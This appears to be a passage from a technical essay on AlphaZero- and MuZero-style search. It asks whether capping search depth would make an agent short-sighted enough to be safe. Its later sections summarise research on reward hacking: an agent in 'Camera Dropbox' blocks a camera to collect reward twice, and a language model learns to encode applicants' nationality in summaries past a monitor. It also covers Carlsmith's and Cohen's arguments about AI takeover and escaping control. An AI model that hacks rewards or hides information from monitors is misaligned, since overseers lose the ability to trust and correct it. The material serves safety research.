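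With small networks, the method gained an average of 77 Elo points over AlphaZero and 89 over Go-Exploit in 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex. A 77-point lead means winning about 61 percent of games. Tsai and colleagues also continued training a strong 9×9 Go network, where mistakes are rarer. Before the extra training, it won 69.3 percent of its games against a KataGo network of the same depth. Afterwards the figures were:

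| Method for the extra training | Win rate against KataGo |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 70.2% |
| Go-Exploit | 69.2% |
| Regret-guided starts | 78.2% |

One of the stored positions required White to set up a seki, a standoff in which neither player can safely capture the other's stones. The program's win rate from this position rose from 47 percent to more than 90 percent within a few rounds of training. Its win rate from another position with the same structure also rose, from 47 to 85 percent.

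Tsai and colleagues also tried the method with MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man, using an n-step return in place of z. The modified agent scored 5,166 points, compared with 3,704 for ordinary MuZero with the same training. Both scores are far below the original MuZero's, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would affect a fully trained agent.

Regret depends on the final result, so it can miss an error that both players share, such as KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups. The method might still find that weakness if some games happened to end in a capture. Tsai and colleagues tested only on small boards and didn't check for this error.

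### Checking the network against itself

Some errors can be seen without knowing the result of the game, because the network's policy and value contradict each other. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, note that AlphaZero's loss trains the two separately and has no term that makes them agree. The policy can favour a winning move while the value rates the same position as lost.

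They first tested AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, where they could compare the value network's predictions with the true value of every legal position. AlphaZero soon played perfectly, but its value network was confidently wrong in about 4 percent of positions, predicting a loss where the player could force a win, or the reverse. The largest errors were in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. Search and the policy network kept these errors from affecting play. They did the same for Hamrick and colleagues' agents until breadth-first search exposed the value network's errors. An opponent can remove that protection by steering the game into unfamiliar positions.

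Grupen and colleagues changed the training so that the program sometimes picks its move by comparing the value network's estimates one move ahead. Errors in those estimates then lead to games that can correct them. The researchers also copy each position by rotating or mirroring the board or swapping the players' pieces, and add the copy whose estimate differs most from the original's to the training data. Equivalent positions should have the same estimate, so if the estimates differ, at least one is wrong, and this check doesn't need a game result.

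The share of tic-tac-toe positions that were confidently misjudged fell to 0.6 percent. An alternative version of AlphaZero that started its training games from random positions made almost no such errors, but its policy and value still disagreed strongly. Training on a wider range of positions therefore doesn't by itself make the two consistent.

For larger games, Grupen and colleagues searched for errors by making a trained AlphaZero play its least likely moves against itself. In Connect Four, this produced 52,768 endgame positions with a squared value error above 1. The new training reduced the average error on these positions from 2.36 to 1.29 and the disagreement between policy and value by 56 percent. They chose the positions because AlphaZero misjudged them, so a differently trained network would probably do somewhat better on them anyway. An error above 1 is possible only in positions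 that are truly won or lost, so a network that rated all of them as draws would have an average error of 1, which is lower than 1.29.

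## Limiting search depth as a way to make an agent short-sighted

When the value network misjudges a position, a deeper search can make the program's choices take more distant consequences into account. Some AI safety researchers would prefer short-sighted agents, because an agent that plans only a few steps ahead should have little reason to pursue distant goals, such as gaining influence now to use later. Capping search depth seems to be the simplest way to apply this idea to a program that plans by tree search, but a capped AlphaZero would still score its leaves with a value network that learned from whole games.

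### Why a short horizon might be safer

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that an advanced AI system built to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop when it can, if they may at some point withhold the reward. The paper extends this argument to long-term planning agents in general. Jakub Kraus, who interviewed Cohen for a policy podcast, gives the paper's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a goal better over a long time horizon.

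The proposal would bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources they need. Cohen argues in the interview that testing cannot replace these rules because an agent able to escape human control may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. He accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless, and he would relax the rules once researchers know how to build safe ones.

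*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Joe Carlsmith, explains how a short horizon would help protect against an AI takeover. If a takeover won't be feasible for at least six months, a model that seeks reward only within a shorter episode gains nothing by helping to prepare one. It might even report other systems that were preparing one, if that earned it more reward. This protection weakens as episodes get longer, and developers who want a model to do long tasks may well train it on long episodes.

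Cohen's own design takes the idea furthest. In *Boxed Myopic AI*, an agent talks with a person in a sealed room. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice would affect the outside world, but none of its rewards depend on those effects. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) proves, under its assumptions, that such an agent becomes human-level intelligent and unambitious in the limit. The paper offers only informal arguments for the period before that. Cohen also concedes that the sealed room would be inconvenient for some commercial uses.

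These arguments concern the period over which rewards count. Applying them to search depth is an inference that the definition of a long-term planning agent does little to support. A chess program that searches two moves ahead and picks the move most likely to win sixty moves later still ranks its options by their long-term effect. AlphaZero is far too narrow for the proposed ban to matter, but a more general agent with the same design would meet the definition despite its short search.

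Hamrick and colleagues point out that developers can use model-free methods to reproduce a search capped at one move. Cohen's central example of a long-term planning agent is a reinforcement learning agent with a long reward horizon, whether or not it uses search. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. A depth cap wouldn't shorten these sequences either, since a program with a two-step search can still make 27,000 decisions in one Atari game.

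### The period over which training rewards a model

Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes two meanings of the word. The "intuitive episode" is a natural unit that designers choose, such as one game of chess, with reward given at the end. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training actually penalises a model for ignoring consequences. Finding it requires working out which later events influence the network's updates.

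Carlsmith uses chess only as an example, so extending the distinction to AlphaZero and MuZero is again an inference. In AlphaZero, the intuitive and incentivized episodes are the same, because the final result labels every position in the game. On Atari, MuZero's incentivized episode extends over the rest of the game, with a weight that shrinks with the discount. Its value target includes only ten observed rewards, but bootstrapping also carries back later ones, as in the 200-step corridor. Capping the search at two steps changes neither AlphaZero's use of the final result nor MuZero's discount.

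Even an algorithm that ignores later episodes can produce behaviour that benefits them. Carlsmith describes a test in which an agent can either take 1 point each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day is a separate episode, so an agent that counts only that day's reward should take the point. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, simple agents that learned by policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, took the point. Some agents that used Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, gave the 10 points to the next day's agent almost 90 percent of the time.

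This is probably because the agent's estimate for giving is an average over the days when it gave. If those days often followed other days when it gave, the average includes the 10 points it had just received. Carlsmith therefore advises developers to examine the training process closely and run experiments before relying on a nominal horizon.

A short incentivized episode also doesn't guarantee a short-term goal. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model that aims to collect as many coins as possible over all time might earn just as much reward, and training would then create no direct pressure against that goal.

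### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that shortens the training horizon and replaces the missing foresight with human judgement. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers don't want. They worry most about hacks that take several steps, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones and people may not understand the strategy.

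Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, in which an overseer judges how useful the action will be later. A less strict version counts M further steps:

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^{M} r_{i+M} + r^{A}$$

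Here r^A is the approval at the point where the count stops. The formula has almost the same form as the score of a search line, with the approval in place of the leaf value. The leaf value depends on the program's own results, whereas the overseer gives the approval without seeing the outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with the strict version has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a bad step look good to a human rater, and it can still commit single-step hacks.

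One experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a grid. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can collect the reward twice. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and a penalty of 0.01 for each step.

Suppose the intended solution takes 10 steps and the hack takes 25. The returns are 0.90 and 1.75. An agent that searches one step ahead then behaves very differently depending on its leaf values:

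- If the leaf values give the best available return, the first step of the hack scores 1.75. The intended first step scores 1.73, because the agent could still step back and carry out the hack, in 27 steps altogether. The agent starts the hack, although its search sees neither the camera nor the hole.
- If the leaf values describe a player that always pushes in a single box, the intended first step scores 0.90. The first step of the hack scores about 0.88, because that player would have to step back and then do the task properly. The agent does what its designers intended.
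- If the leaves have no values, every step scores −0.01 and the agent picks one arbitrarily.

Farquhar and colleagues used single-box leaf values as their approval score. With a one-step horizon, the agent didn't learn the hack. As they lengthened the horizon, it found the hack more often.

A test with language models shows what happens when the approval depends on results. A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70 percent of the time.

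With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in its summaries without triggering the monitor. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its performance.

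Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on outcomes. A frozen model finished each case, and its loan decision determined the reward for the summary. The trained model again learned to signal nationality, even though its training covered only one step. A depth cap in AlphaZero is similar, because a short search would still use a score that comes from finished games. AlphaGo's play-outs are an even closer match, since a fixed policy finished the game from each leaf. Both comparisons are inferences from the loan experiment.

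Farquhar and colleagues discuss AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. This is a loss in Go, where the reward is exactly what the designers want. But where the reward may be flawed, a strategy that nobody understands could equally be a hack. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for today's, whose risks they consider limited.

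### Eight combinations of depth and leaf score

The table applies these arguments to AlphaZero and MuZero. "No cap" means that only the number of simulations limits the search.

| Leaf score | Search depth | What the agent can still aim at | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result (AlphaZero, MuZero on board games) | Two moves | A win at any distance, if the network recognises positions that lead to it | Experiment, in part: Boige and colleagues' one-move player in Connect Four and Hex; Hamrick and colleagues' capped agents in 9×9 Go |
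| Final result | No cap | The same, plus wins that the network misses and the search reaches | Experiment: matches and longer thinking times in Go |
| Discounted return (MuZero on Atari) | Two moves | Rewards far beyond the search, with less weight for longer delays | Experiment, in part: capped agents on most tasks; R2D2's gain in Skiing from a higher discount factor, without any search |
| Discounted return | No cap | The same rewards, with the same discount | Experiment, in part: nearly equal Skiing scores for MuZero and R2D2 |
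| Handcrafted formula | Two moves | Whatever the formula counts, such as material or king safety | Argument, with Berliner's chess examples |
| Handcrafted formula | No cap | The same features further ahead, and the end of the game if the search reaches it | Argument, with examples from conventional chess engines |
| None | Two moves | Rewards within two moves | Argument: follows from the scoring formula |
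| None | No cap | Rewards that the simulations reach | Argument, consistent with Jiang and colleagues' tests of search depth |

Both experiments on capped agents measured how well they played. Neither gave an agent the chance to gather influence for later use, so they support the safety conclusion only indirectly. However, good play in Connect Four requires setting up a win many moves in advance, and a one-move player did this almost as well as AlphaZero. Hamrick and colleagues' evidence is weaker here because their capped agents played the final test without search.

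Only the version with a two-move cap and no leaf score is short-sighted in the way the safety argument requires, and it would be nearly useless at chess, where every reward before the last move is zero. The handcrafted formula limits the agent to what its programmers thought to include, but it can still encode human foresight. For example, programmers reward king safety because it helps to win games much later. Farquhar and colleagues list a hand-coded function among the ways to produce approval, so this row comes closest to their method.

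### What a depth limit can still do

One argument for depth limits is that they still restrict the explicit plan. Suppose a harmful strategy pays off after 30 steps and never occurred in training. Training would not have taught the value network to rate the strategy's first steps highly. A 30-step search with correct rules could discover the strategy, but a two-step search could not. The cap therefore shortens the effective planning horizon where the value estimates are poor, as in the positions that Go programs misjudge.

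This protection can disappear with further training. If random exploration completes the strategy even once, training can carry its reward back to the first step, as in the corridor. Developers also start games from neglected positions to try to remove errors, which would make the cap less restrictive. The cap would also prevent the search from finding distant harm, such as the coming death of a group of Go stones.

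A short search is also easier to inspect. With 35 legal moves at each turn, a two-ply search in chess has at most 1,225 lines, and a person could in principle read them all. But each line ends in a number such as 0.6, and that number doesn't show which later events the network associates with the position. The network may also calculate further ahead internally, as the evidence from Leela suggests. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's related objection from 2020 that a model trained short-sightedly could still learn to optimise internally.

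A hard cut-off has an advantage over a discount because it ignores distant rewards however large they are. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100,000 that is 100 steps away is still worth 2.66, more than a reward of 1 now. An agent that could seize control of its own reward might expect one that large. If training counts only the next ten rewards, the distant one is worth nothing. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about their M-step version, but add that with several steps, later rewards can still affect the agent indirectly by shaping its next few actions.

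A depth cut-off works only if the leaf score excludes rewards beyond it, and designers would still have to choose the depth. In Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task when approval scores were noisier, but too long a horizon led to the hack. Even with very noisy scores, some horizons gave good performance without the hack. The researchers could find these horizons because they had built the hack and could see when the agent used it.
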